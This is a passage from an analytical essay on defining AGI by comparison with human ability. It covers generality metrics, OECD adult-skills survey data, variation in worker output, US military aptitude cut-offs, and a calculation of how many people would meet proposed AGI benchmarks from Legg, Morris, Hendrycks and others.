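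One commenter under *Response to Blake Richards* proposed an even lower standard, an unmotivated undergraduate who wants to finish a project with as little understanding as possible. The commenter thought a future language model could meet this standard without any major advance, if it counts as general intelligence. Byrnes answered that whether to call such a model generally intelligent is a matter of semantics, because the systems he worries about are like von Neumann. That is a fair answer for his purpose, which is to warn of danger, but it also means that his examples set a much higher standard than his account of generality does.

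### Separating capability from generality

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) argue in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that generality depends on difficulty. No system can solve everything, but one can solve nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. They give the example of a pocket calculator, which people would call general for multiplication even though it fails on every number too long for its display. People would not call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. Both fail on infinitely many problems, but the pocket calculator fails only on the large ones.

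Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a measure. Each task has a numerical difficulty h, and ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. The graph of ψ(h) against h is called the agent characteristic curve. It usually starts high for easy tasks and falls as tasks get harder.

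Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on where that area lies. The calculation uses a second quantity, M, in which each success counts in proportion to its difficulty, and from it a quantity called spread, S. Generality, Γ, is the reciprocal of spread:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent solves all the easiest tasks and none of the harder ones. Then 2M equals Ψ² and the spread is zero. The spread grows as the agent solves more hard tasks while failing easier ones.

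An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5, an M of 5²/2 = 12.5 and a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0. An agent that does the same up to difficulty 2 has a capability of 2, an M of 2²/2 = 2 and a spread of √(4 − 4) = 0. Since the reciprocal of zero counts here as infinite, both agents are as general as an agent can be, although the first is much more capable. The table adds four less tidy cases.

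| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Everything up to 4, and half of the tasks from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything up to 1, and half of the tasks from 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the tasks at every level up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, and everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

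The two agents with a generality of 1 resemble real people, whose performance falls gradually as problems get harder. Their curves have the same shape, but one lies three levels lower. So low capability does not entail low generality. Someone who copes with easy problems of every kind and struggles with moderately hard ones can be just as general as an expert who struggles only with very hard ones. *General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, similarly argues, without the mathematics, that an ability that works on a very wide variety of problems need not perform at a roughly human level.

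An average score would hide all this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each get 62.5% on the same six tasks. One has similar scores on all six, and the other does well on some and fails two completely. The first looks more even, but sorting the questions by difficulty and subject shows that it misses every question in one subject, however easy, while the second answers the easy questions consistently and fails mainly on the hard ones. Dhar and colleagues likewise argue that two systems with the same average are not equivalent if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They want researchers to evaluate generality instead of asking whether models are intelligent, although one of their own definitions of generality is an average over tasks.

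The measure has no built-in cut-off and could not define AGI by itself. Even a stone has a spread of zero, because it solves nothing. A definition of AGI therefore also needs a minimum capability, and that minimum depends again on the choice of comparison group.

The result also depends on the measure of difficulty. If a task counts as hard when many people fail it, multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard and recognising a friend in the street is easy. A scale based on the number of computing steps might reverse that order, so the same machine could be very general on one scale and very specialised on the other.

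### What the measure found in people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to results from people, other animals and AI systems. To compare tests with different scales, they converted generality to a range from −1 to +1. A value of 0 means success does not depend on difficulty, and a negative value means an agent does worse on the easier tasks. The last column of the table shows how closely generality and capability were correlated.

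| Test | Who took it | Average generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route through mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Completing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
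| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Physical and social puzzles | People, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The mazes are the best evidence about differences among people because so many took part. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so less capable people were about as general as more capable ones. About 13% had negative values, perhaps because they used a strategy that suited only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. Among the 48 people who completed letter series, however, the correlation was 0.36, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. Low capability therefore does not entail low generality, though the two may occur together in some kinds of task.

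People and machines also differed on the letter series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns in the letters had very high capability scores but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that had the kind of pattern they looked for, but failed easy ones that had another kind. The researchers compared one person directly with such a program and found the person less capable but more general.

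The researchers conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, with some exceptions. On one test, people and simple trial-and-error learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. The very high correlation for object recognition may be an effect of the test, which covered only a small range of difficulty.

An older hypothesis about the g factor predicts that g is more pronounced in less able groups. If something similar held for the generality of individuals, the most capable individuals would be the least general. Only the flower-classifying programs showed this pattern clearly, and it disappeared when the researchers measured difficulty differently.

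The averages can't rank the species, because each test has its own scale of difficulty. Most of the tests also covered only one kind of task. A person who solves every easy maze and fails only the hard ones is general at mazes, but this doesn't show whether she can also write a letter or calm a crying child. The AI results predate today's language models. The study does show that capability and generality can vary separately in practice as well as in the formula.

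### Are humans general at all?

Some researchers deny that any human has general intelligence. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. An AGI would then be able to acquire every ability of every possible narrow system. Machines can already estimate what a speaker's face looks like from their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy thinks that no unaided human could learn to do these things efficiently. Because a person can't be tested indefinitely, he suggests estimating how fast people learn a task and showing that even 120 years would be too short.

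If people really cannot learn these skills, the conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is the weak point. Yampolskiy notes that humans can't learn animal "languages" and animals can't learn chess, so by his criterion neither is general. If a single machine had one skill that nobody else could learn, no other agent would count as general. He accepts that this makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing. But people would then need another term for what a person has and a chess program lacks, and he supplies one when he says that humans and animals have "limited domain generality". The criterion doesn't single out below-average people, because von Neumann fails it too.

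Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment that Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In the experiment, a surgeon cuts one of an infant's optic nerves and inserts a device that reconnects its fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual part of the brain has mostly local connections, which work because neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring points of the image. The number of ways to order a million fibres has over five million digits, and human vision is adapted to a tiny fraction of those orderings.

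LeCun is probably right about the child's eyesight, and the example shows that human learning relies on built-in assumptions. But people could still solve the problem through engineering. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so an engineer who recorded the signals could work out which fibres belonged together and build a device to put them back in order. She could do this even though her own visual cortex could not, and this is the ability Byrnes has in mind.

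Chollet concludes that humans are general only within a limited range, and he still uses the word "general" for that range. His examples involve thinking rather than eyesight. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point not yet visited. They also struggle to picture four dimensions.

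Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues would drop it. They argue that evolution shaped people for a narrow set of tasks, and that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers can run programs that beat him easily, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. They also argue that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on some tasks.

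They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark. Their own definition still relies on a comparison with humans, though. If exceeding humans at chess means beating Magnus Carlsen, then the benchmark is the best human in every field. They also don't specify what makes a task useful.

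### General without being universal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in a December 2025 post on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to Goldfeder and colleagues. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

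Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they doubt, a person has limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. This is a good reply to the claim about what brains could do in principle, because that claim, like Deutsch's argument, relies on unlimited time and memory.

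But the tiny share matters less than it seems to. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules that give a yes or a no for each combination, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the answers already seen give no clue to the rest, and no learner could do better than memorise them. A definition of generality that required success on such problems would therefore exclude every possible learner.

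Byrnes distinguishes "general" from "universal" without relying on Hassabis's claim about computation. Someone who says that Boston has nice weather in general does not mean every day, whereas a general proof in mathematics has to cover every case. Byrnes uses "general" in the first sense, as the opposite of "specific". *General intelligence* adds that people can launch space probes to other planets but cannot reverse certain scrambling functions used in cryptography. The second fact does not imply that humans' advantage over chimpanzees in how much they can learn is unremarkable.

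This reply is convincing but incomplete. LeCun and Yampolskiy show that humans are not universal, which few of their opponents deny. Most people, including most of those with below-average ability, are general in the everyday sense, but that sense does not specify how many kinds of task an intelligence must handle to count as general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, with levels from 0 to 5. A level 0 system can do nothing in any domain. A level 1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and a level 2 system masters a family of related tasks, such as board games. Level 3 covers several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. A level 4 system can work successfully in most human cognitive domains, and a level 5 system can do the entire range of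 human cognitive tasks.

No individual is at level 5. A person's level below that depends on what "successfully" means, which is why Morris and colleagues combine generality with separate levels of performance. If it means well enough for everyday life, most adults are at level 4, because they can talk, plan, count money, find their way and judge other people's moods. If it means well enough to be paid for the work, a good translator who can do little else professionally is at level 2.

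## How much people differ in ability and in output at work

Most adults can talk, plan and find their way around, but they differ widely in how well they read, calculate and solve problems. The broadest evidence comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran in 2022 and 2023. According to Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies took the tests, representing 673 million adults aged 16 to 65.

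### Reading, arithmetic and problem solving

The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports scores on scales from 0 to 500, divided into levels that are mostly 50 points wide. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal when the situation may change along the way. The table shows the average share of adults at each level across the participating OECD countries.

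| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

Adults below Level 1 in literacy can tell whether a sentence makes sense, and most of them can read a short, simple paragraph. In numeracy, they can solve one-step problems that use whole numbers and have little or no text. In problem solving, they can manage very simple problems that don't change, but only with prompts and explicit support.

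Adults at Level 4 in literacy can work through long, dense texts on unfamiliar subjects and weigh subtle claims. The survey had no tasks hard enough to show directly what Level 5 readers can do, partly because such tasks take too long. Adults at Level 5 in numeracy can judge whether data support a claim. The best problem solvers can handle poorly defined problems that change unexpectedly as they work on them.

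The average literacy score is 260 and the standard deviation is 55. In a typical country, the person at the 90th percentile scores 140 points more than the person at the 10th, a gap of almost three levels. In the United States, the gap is over 160 points.

The levels are defined by cut-off scores. A reader who scores 225 is in Level 1 and one who scores 226 is in Level 2, though nobody could tell the two apart. Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, says that human abilities vary continuously and that, with a few clinical exceptions, people don't fall into separate categories. This fits the spectrum view but does not refute the threshold view, since everyone in the survey could be above the threshold.

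### How one ability predicts another

Adults who are weak in literacy, numeracy or problem solving are often weak in the others too. In Japan, 10% of adults score at Level 1 or below in literacy, 10% in numeracy and 11% in problem solving. If the three skills were unrelated, only about one adult in 900 would score that low in all three, but 7% of Japanese adults do. The average across OECD countries is 18%, according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. Some of this overlap comes from the tests, since a numeracy problem written in words also requires reading.

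People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the g factor captures it. Most correlations between tests lie between about 0.3 and 0.7, with the highest values for similar tests such as vocabulary and general knowledge. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score one standard deviation below the mean on the first will score, on average, half a standard deviation below the mean on the second. But their individual scores vary a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 28% of these people will score above the mean on the second test.

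Single questions have much weaker correlations. Lubinski gives the example of 50 varied questions with an average correlation of only 0.15 between any two. The share of the differences in total scores that reflects what the questions have in common is then

50 × 0.15 / (1 + 49 × 0.15) = 7.5 / 8.35 ≈ 0.90

Most of what affects a person's answer to one question doesn't affect their answer to the next, so these influences largely cancel out when the examiner adds up the answers. A test that mixes puzzles, sums and word questions can therefore give a stable estimate of g.

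People with high g scores tend to learn faster, especially at school. Lubinski, a strong advocate of ability testing, cites a 1922 finding that the top 5% of first-year students at major American universities could take in five times as much academic material in the same time as the bottom 5%. He also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, who call general mental ability "by far the best single predictor of important outcomes".

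Common hiring methods now seem to predict job performance less well than earlier estimates suggested. A review led by Sackett (2021) reduced the estimated correlations between these methods and job performance by 0.10 to 0.20. It ranked structured interviews, in which all applicants answer the same questions, above every other method. If a correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the share of the differences in performance that it accounts for falls from 25% to 9%.

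Workers who do one part of a job well also tend to do the other parts well. A supervisor who likes a worker may rate everything she does highly, but Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, conclude that this bias alone does not explain the pattern. Researchers have not agreed on what does. g predicts which workers will probably do better than others, but it does not identify tasks that a person with a low score cannot do.

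### How much output varies between workers

Test scores rank people but don't show how many times better one person is than another. A reader who scores 300 on a test is not twice as good as one who scores 150. Output at work can be compared this way, because a clerk who processes 40 forms an hour does twice as much as one who processes 20.

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, adjusted earlier data on workers' output for measurement error and selective hiring. Measurement error exaggerates the differences between workers, and selective hiring narrows them because employers have already turned away many of the people who would have done worst. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in jobs of high complexity. It was considerably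 larger in sales jobs.

If the average worker in each group produces 100 units, a worker one standard deviation below average produces 81 units in a simple job, 68 in a moderately complex one and 52 in a very complex one. If output follows a bell curve, about one worker in six in each group produces less than that.

The standard deviation of 48% for complex jobs is also a reason to doubt that output in them follows a bell curve. If it did, about 2% of workers would have negative output. Some workers do reduce their team's total output, such as a programmer whose mistakes take colleagues weeks to repair. But the curve may instead be lopsided, with many modest performers and a few very productive ones.

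O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual output usually follows a lopsided curve. In 94% of their 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, a power law fitted better than a bell curve. In a power law, each time the level of output doubles, the number of people who reach it falls by the same factor. If that factor is four, then of 1,000 people who have published at least one paper, 250 have published at least two, about 62 at least four and about 16 at least eight.

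The top 1% of workers produce about 2.3% of all output if output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% of the mean, but about half if it follows a power law in which a fifth of workers produce four-fifths of the output.

The largest of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields who had published in one of the five leading journals of their field between 2000 and mid-2009. The researchers averaged just under two papers each in those journals, but the median was one, and about two-thirds of them were below the average. In fields like these, a machine that equalled the median researcher's output would fall well short of the mean.

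Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that extreme departures from the bell curve often result from how researchers measure performance. They set out seven conditions for a fair measure. It must reflect behaviour, combine several kinds of behaviour, cover the full range of both performers and performance, apply to a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, a bell curve fitted better when the measures came closer to meeting these conditions.

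Several of the samples that O'Boyle and Aguinis used left out low performers or mixed careers of very different lengths. Their study of researchers excluded everyone who had published nothing in a leading journal. Their count of career points in American professional basketball combined players who lasted a few games with players who lasted 15 years or more. They also tested single teams in single seasons, and a power law fitted better than a normal distribution in 84 of 94 cases. Using single seasons reduces the problem of career length, but each of these samples had at most 30 athletes, all good enough to play professionally.

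Even where the heavy tail in output is real, it may be weak evidence of differences in ability. Some authors stay on a bestseller list 25 times longer than the median author on it. A commenter on the forum post *How much does performance differ between people* suspects that they are only slightly more talented but sell in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Millions of people can read the same novel, whereas a cook can make only so many meals in an evening. Another participant points out that multiplying two abilities does not by itself create a heavy tail. If output were the product of two independent traits that each varied as much as IQ scores do, the top 1% of people would produce only about 1.6% of the total.

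Beck and colleagues have the better argument about ordinary jobs, where one person's work reaches a limited number of customers. A few people do account for a disproportionate share of papers, prizes and sales, whatever the cause. But a sample can fit a power law better than a bell curve without fitting either well, so the exact shape of the tail remains uncertain.

### Schooling, language and circumstances

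A low score does not show why a person scored low. The OECD's *Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* points out that literacy and numeracy come largely from formal education. Adults with a university or college education score 33 points higher in literacy than adults who stopped after upper secondary school, who score 43 points higher than those who left earlier. Schooling probably explains part of these gaps, but people who find learning easy also tend to stay at school longer.

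Adults with at least one parent who went to university or college score 50 points higher than adults whose parents did not finish upper secondary school. That is almost a full standard deviation, and it could reflect money, books at home, better schools, genes or all of these. National differences are even larger. The average adult scores 296 (Level 3) in Finland and 218 (Level 1) in Chile. These scores do not show that most Finns are intelligent and most Chileans are not.

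The language of the test also affects the survey's results, which include people who spoke it too poorly to take the full test and completed only a short doorstep interview. They could have included highly skilled people, such as a surgeon who had recently arrived from abroad.

Better schooling would raise many scores without making people equal. Lubinski points out that even siblings who grow up together differ greatly in how long they need to master a subject, and that good teaching can widen the gaps because fast learners gain the most from it. His evidence is strongest for academic learning. At work, people's output also depends on their tools, their colleagues and their experience in the job.

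### The US military's minimum score

The US armed forces have a formal cut-off for aptitude. Applicants take the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers arithmetic, mathematics, reading and vocabulary, and receive a percentile relative to a national sample of young people. Those below the 10th percentile are normally ineligible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Future Servicemember Preparatory Courses* (2026). The Defense Department describes applicants between the 10th and 30th percentiles as below average in "trainability and on-the-job performance".

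Low scorers cause the armed services more difficulty on average. During the Vietnam War, Project 100,000 took in recruits whom the services would otherwise have rejected, most of whom scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles. They completed training less often than other recruits, left early more often and had more disciplinary problems.

But high scorers are expensive to recruit, because they have better offers from colleges and civilian employers. The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) describes how analysts weighed the costs of recruiting, training and paying soldiers, and of losing them early, against performance. An early model calculated the cost of each month served by an infantryman who could pass a test of his job. The Army's 1980 intake, half of it from between the 10th and 30th percentiles, was expensive by this measure,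 but the best mix included about 18% from that group. The 10th-percentile minimum is older than these models. Before them, military standards came mostly from judgement and negotiation.

The services also once lowered their standards by accident. From 1976 to 1980, an error in the scoring formula for the entrance test inflated low scores, and about 250,000 people enlisted whom the services would normally have turned away. After the discovery, a research project tested more than 15,000 troops on their actual work. Across 25 jobs, the gap in performance between recruits from the 10th to 30th percentiles on the entrance test and those above the 64th was only about half a standard deviation. Low scorers with three years of service did about as well as recruits from just above the median with one year. In an older test for infantrymen, 70% of low scorers passed, compared with over 90% of the highest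 scorers.

Other parts of the rules have nothing to do with intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024), recruits from between the 10th and 30th percentiles may make up at most 4% of a service's annual intake, though the Secretary of Defense can raise this to 20%. Until 2023 the limit was 20%. Applicants without a high-school diploma generally need to reach the 31st percentile, but a service that is short of recruits may not reject them solely for lacking a diploma. Each military occupation has its own minimum, as the National Research Council explains, so the same person can qualify as a cook and be turned down as a technician.

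Recruits can cross a cut-off within weeks. The Army runs a course for low scorers that teaches arithmetic reasoning, reading comprehension and word knowledge (DoD Inspector General, 2025). Recruits raised their scores by an average of 17 points in the course's first months, according to the U.S. Army's *Future Soldier Preparatory Course to expand based on initial success*. A rise from 25 to 42 would take someone from the restricted group into the average one. Some of the gain may come from practice with the test, since the Inspector General found that the Army let trainees retake it after as little as seven days instead of the usual six months. Many trainees also had trouble with English. Only about half the participants in the Navy's version of the course went on to basic training during one four-month period in 2024.

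Little of this evidence concerns people below the 10th percentile, because the services have enlisted so few of them. The minimum score for enlistment marks the point below which the military expects the effort of training a recruit to outweigh the benefit, so excluding people who score lower does not show that they lack intelligence.

### What nearly everyone can do

A young man who scores at the 5th percentile on a test will probably still do several difficult things that evening. He might take another route home when his usual street is closed, tell his mother what happened in sentences he has never heard before, notice that she is hiding her worry, and start the potatoes before the fish so that both are ready at the same time.

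Nearly all people acquire these abilities, mostly without formal lessons. By about the age of five, most children can hold a conversation and understand that other people may believe something false. In one test of the second ability, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves the marble to a box. Most five-year-olds know that the first doll will look for it in the basket. People also differ in these abilities. For example, some get lost easily and others misread faces. Profound intellectual disability, brain injury and dementia can leave someone without one or more of these abilities. But someone can be far below average in arithmetic and still have them all.

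Ability tests leave out most of what people have in common, because a question that everyone answers correctly does not help to tell people apart. To find out what adults with very low scores could do, the OECD had to add special tasks, such as choosing the larger of two numbers or spotting a sentence that makes no sense.

The choice of test questions affects how large the differences between people look. If one person answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, the second looks twice as able. If the examiner adds 900 questions that almost everyone can answer, and both people get them all right, their scores become 940 and 980 out of 1,000, and the difference looks small. Anyone who defines AGI by success across "cognitive tasks" must also choose which tasks to count.

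## Which humans should set the bar: anyone, the typical adult, the skilled or the best

Besides a list of tasks, a definition of AGI needs to specify whose performance the machine must match, and whether it must do so on every task, on most of them or only on average. The rule for combining the results can change the share of people who would meet the standard themselves from one in two to about one in eleven.

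### The proposed bars

In a 2023 post that Marcus quotes, Shane Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. He has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point.

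*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, which Legg co-wrote in the same year as his post, mostly compares machines with skilled people instead. An emerging AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. A competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an expert AGI the 90th and a virtuoso AGI the 99th. Artificial superintelligence outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's written English only with that of literate adults fluent in English. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models as emerging AGI, because the models were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most tasks.

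Researchers can easily slip from one comparison group to another. Morris and colleagues put DALL-E 2, an image generator, at the expert level because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their own rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw well. Among professional illustrators, DALL-E 2 might not have reached the 50th percentile.

They also leave open how many tasks count as "most". They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people don't do consistently well on all possible tasks either.

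*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It uses ten domains from a widely used theory of human mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and calls a system AGI if it scores 100%. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models. Both are now out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for showing how the method works.

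| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
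| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored full marks in two domains and zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a gap. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the scores for every domain.

Many well-educated adults would probably not score 100% either. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics goes up to calculus. Many chemists and art historians would miss the questions outside their own field. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than a college degree implies. Requiring full marks in ten domains moves the standard closer to the combined knowledge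 of all educated people, although they don't want to measure machines against that.

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework gives a separate percentile for each of ten faculties, and they do not define any one profile as AGI. Requiring the machine to match the best person in the sample would be stricter than requiring the 99th percentile, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

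The highest bars use the best person for each task. One of them requires an AGI to do anything that any human can do. The AI Futures Project has a similar category, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. The group calls a system a "superintelligence" only if its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. If the median professional scored 60 on some test and the best human 90, a superintelligence would have to score 150.

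| Bar | Comparison group | Level | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's 2023 post | Typical humans | Better than typical | Virtually all tasks that humans can typically do |
| Competent, expert and virtuoso AGI in Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th, 90th and 99th percentile | Most tasks, with the exact share left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adults | Match or exceed | Ten domains added up, with 100% required |
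| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with upper secondary education | Profiles relative to the median and the 99th percentile | Ten separate percentiles and no total |
| "Anything any human can do" | The best human at each task | Equal | Every task |

The table omits the tiers in the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues because those tiers sort evidence and do not set a bar.

### How many people would pass

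If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

If every pair of abilities has a correlation of exactly 0.5 and the scores follow bell curves, one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. To see why, imagine that each person's scores come from eleven random draws from the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten of the draws, E₁ to E₁₀, each belong to one ability. The eleventh, S, is common to all ten abilities, and a high S lowers every score. The score on ability number i is

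Xᵢ = (Eᵢ − S) / √2

The difference between two independent draws has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so dividing by √2 brings the standard deviation back to 1. Any two scores share only S, which contributes half of each score's variance, so their correlation is 0.5, as required. For bell-curve scores of this kind, the correlations determine the joint distribution, so any ten abilities with these correlations give the same answer.

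The median score is 0, and a person is above the median on ability i exactly when Eᵢ is greater than S. She is above the median on all ten abilities when S is the lowest of the eleven draws. All eleven come from the same curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and the probability is 1/11, or about 9%.

The same reasoning covers less strict rules. S is equally likely to have any rank among the draws, from lowest to highest, so a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of the ten abilities, from zero to ten. Two of these eleven possible counts, nine and ten, satisfy a rule that requires at least nine, so the pass rate is 2/11.

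| Requirement | People who would pass |
|---|---|
| Above the median on the average of all ten | 50% |
| Above the median in at least six | 45% |
| Above the median in at least nine | 18% |
| Above the median in all ten | 9% |
| Above the 90th percentile in all ten | about 1 in 600 |
| Above the 99th percentile in all ten | about 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues write that a system whose profile falls below the median in one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. If the ten faculties are correlated at 0.5 in humans, ten out of every eleven people in their sample have significant cognitive weaknesses in this sense. Engineers can still use the profile to find a machine's weak points. But a machine above the median in all ten faculties would have a better profile than the typical person, who is above the median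 in about half.

The exact figure depends on the correlation. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, cite a formula for the probability that n scores with the same correlation ρ are all above the median:

P = E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))ⁿ]

Here Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the share of that curve below x, and E means the average over all values of Z. When ρ is 0.5, the square root is 1, so Φ(Z) is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its tenth power then averages 1/11, which confirms the first calculation.

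Single tests may correlate with each other at less than 0.5. *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*, which pooled data from 137 sets of tests, estimated correlations of between 0.43 and 0.70 between eight kinds of ability and the general factor. If that factor were the only link between the abilities, their average correlation with each other would be about 0.32, and only about 4% of people would be above the median in all ten. But a score that combines several tests of one faculty contains less chance error, so it correlates more strongly with other such scores. Even if those correlations were two-thirds, only about 16% of people would be above the median in all ten.

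Requiring fewer traits still excludes many people. *The number of exceptional people* summarises a calculation by the psychologist Gilles Gignac that only 16.27% of people are above average in intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. That is little more than the 12.5% expected if the three traits were unrelated.

Many ordinary people also score very low on at least one cognitive test. *Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints*, a study of patients with mild brain injuries, found that 39.7% of its community comparison group had at least one score at or below the 5th percentile. One very low score is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong with a person, especially if they have taken many tests.

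Averaging the scores lets half of all people pass, but it also lets a machine make up for an inability to store memories with high scores in algebra. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same defect in their own total score. A mixed rule could require an average above the median and no single ability below the 5th percentile. A machine that could not store memories would then fail, but nearly half of all people would still pass if the correlations between abilities were 0.5, because someone who is above the median overall seldom has any one ability that low.

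These pass rates do not apply to the levels for skilled adults, because the comparison group for those levels changes with the task. A machine has to equal the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting, and no person belongs to more than a few such groups. Nobody alive is a "competent" general intelligence by this standard if the tasks are professional ones, but many people might be if the tasks are more like writing clear English, a skill most adults have. Morris and colleagues do not choose a list of tasks, so their levels could set either bar.

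### The average man

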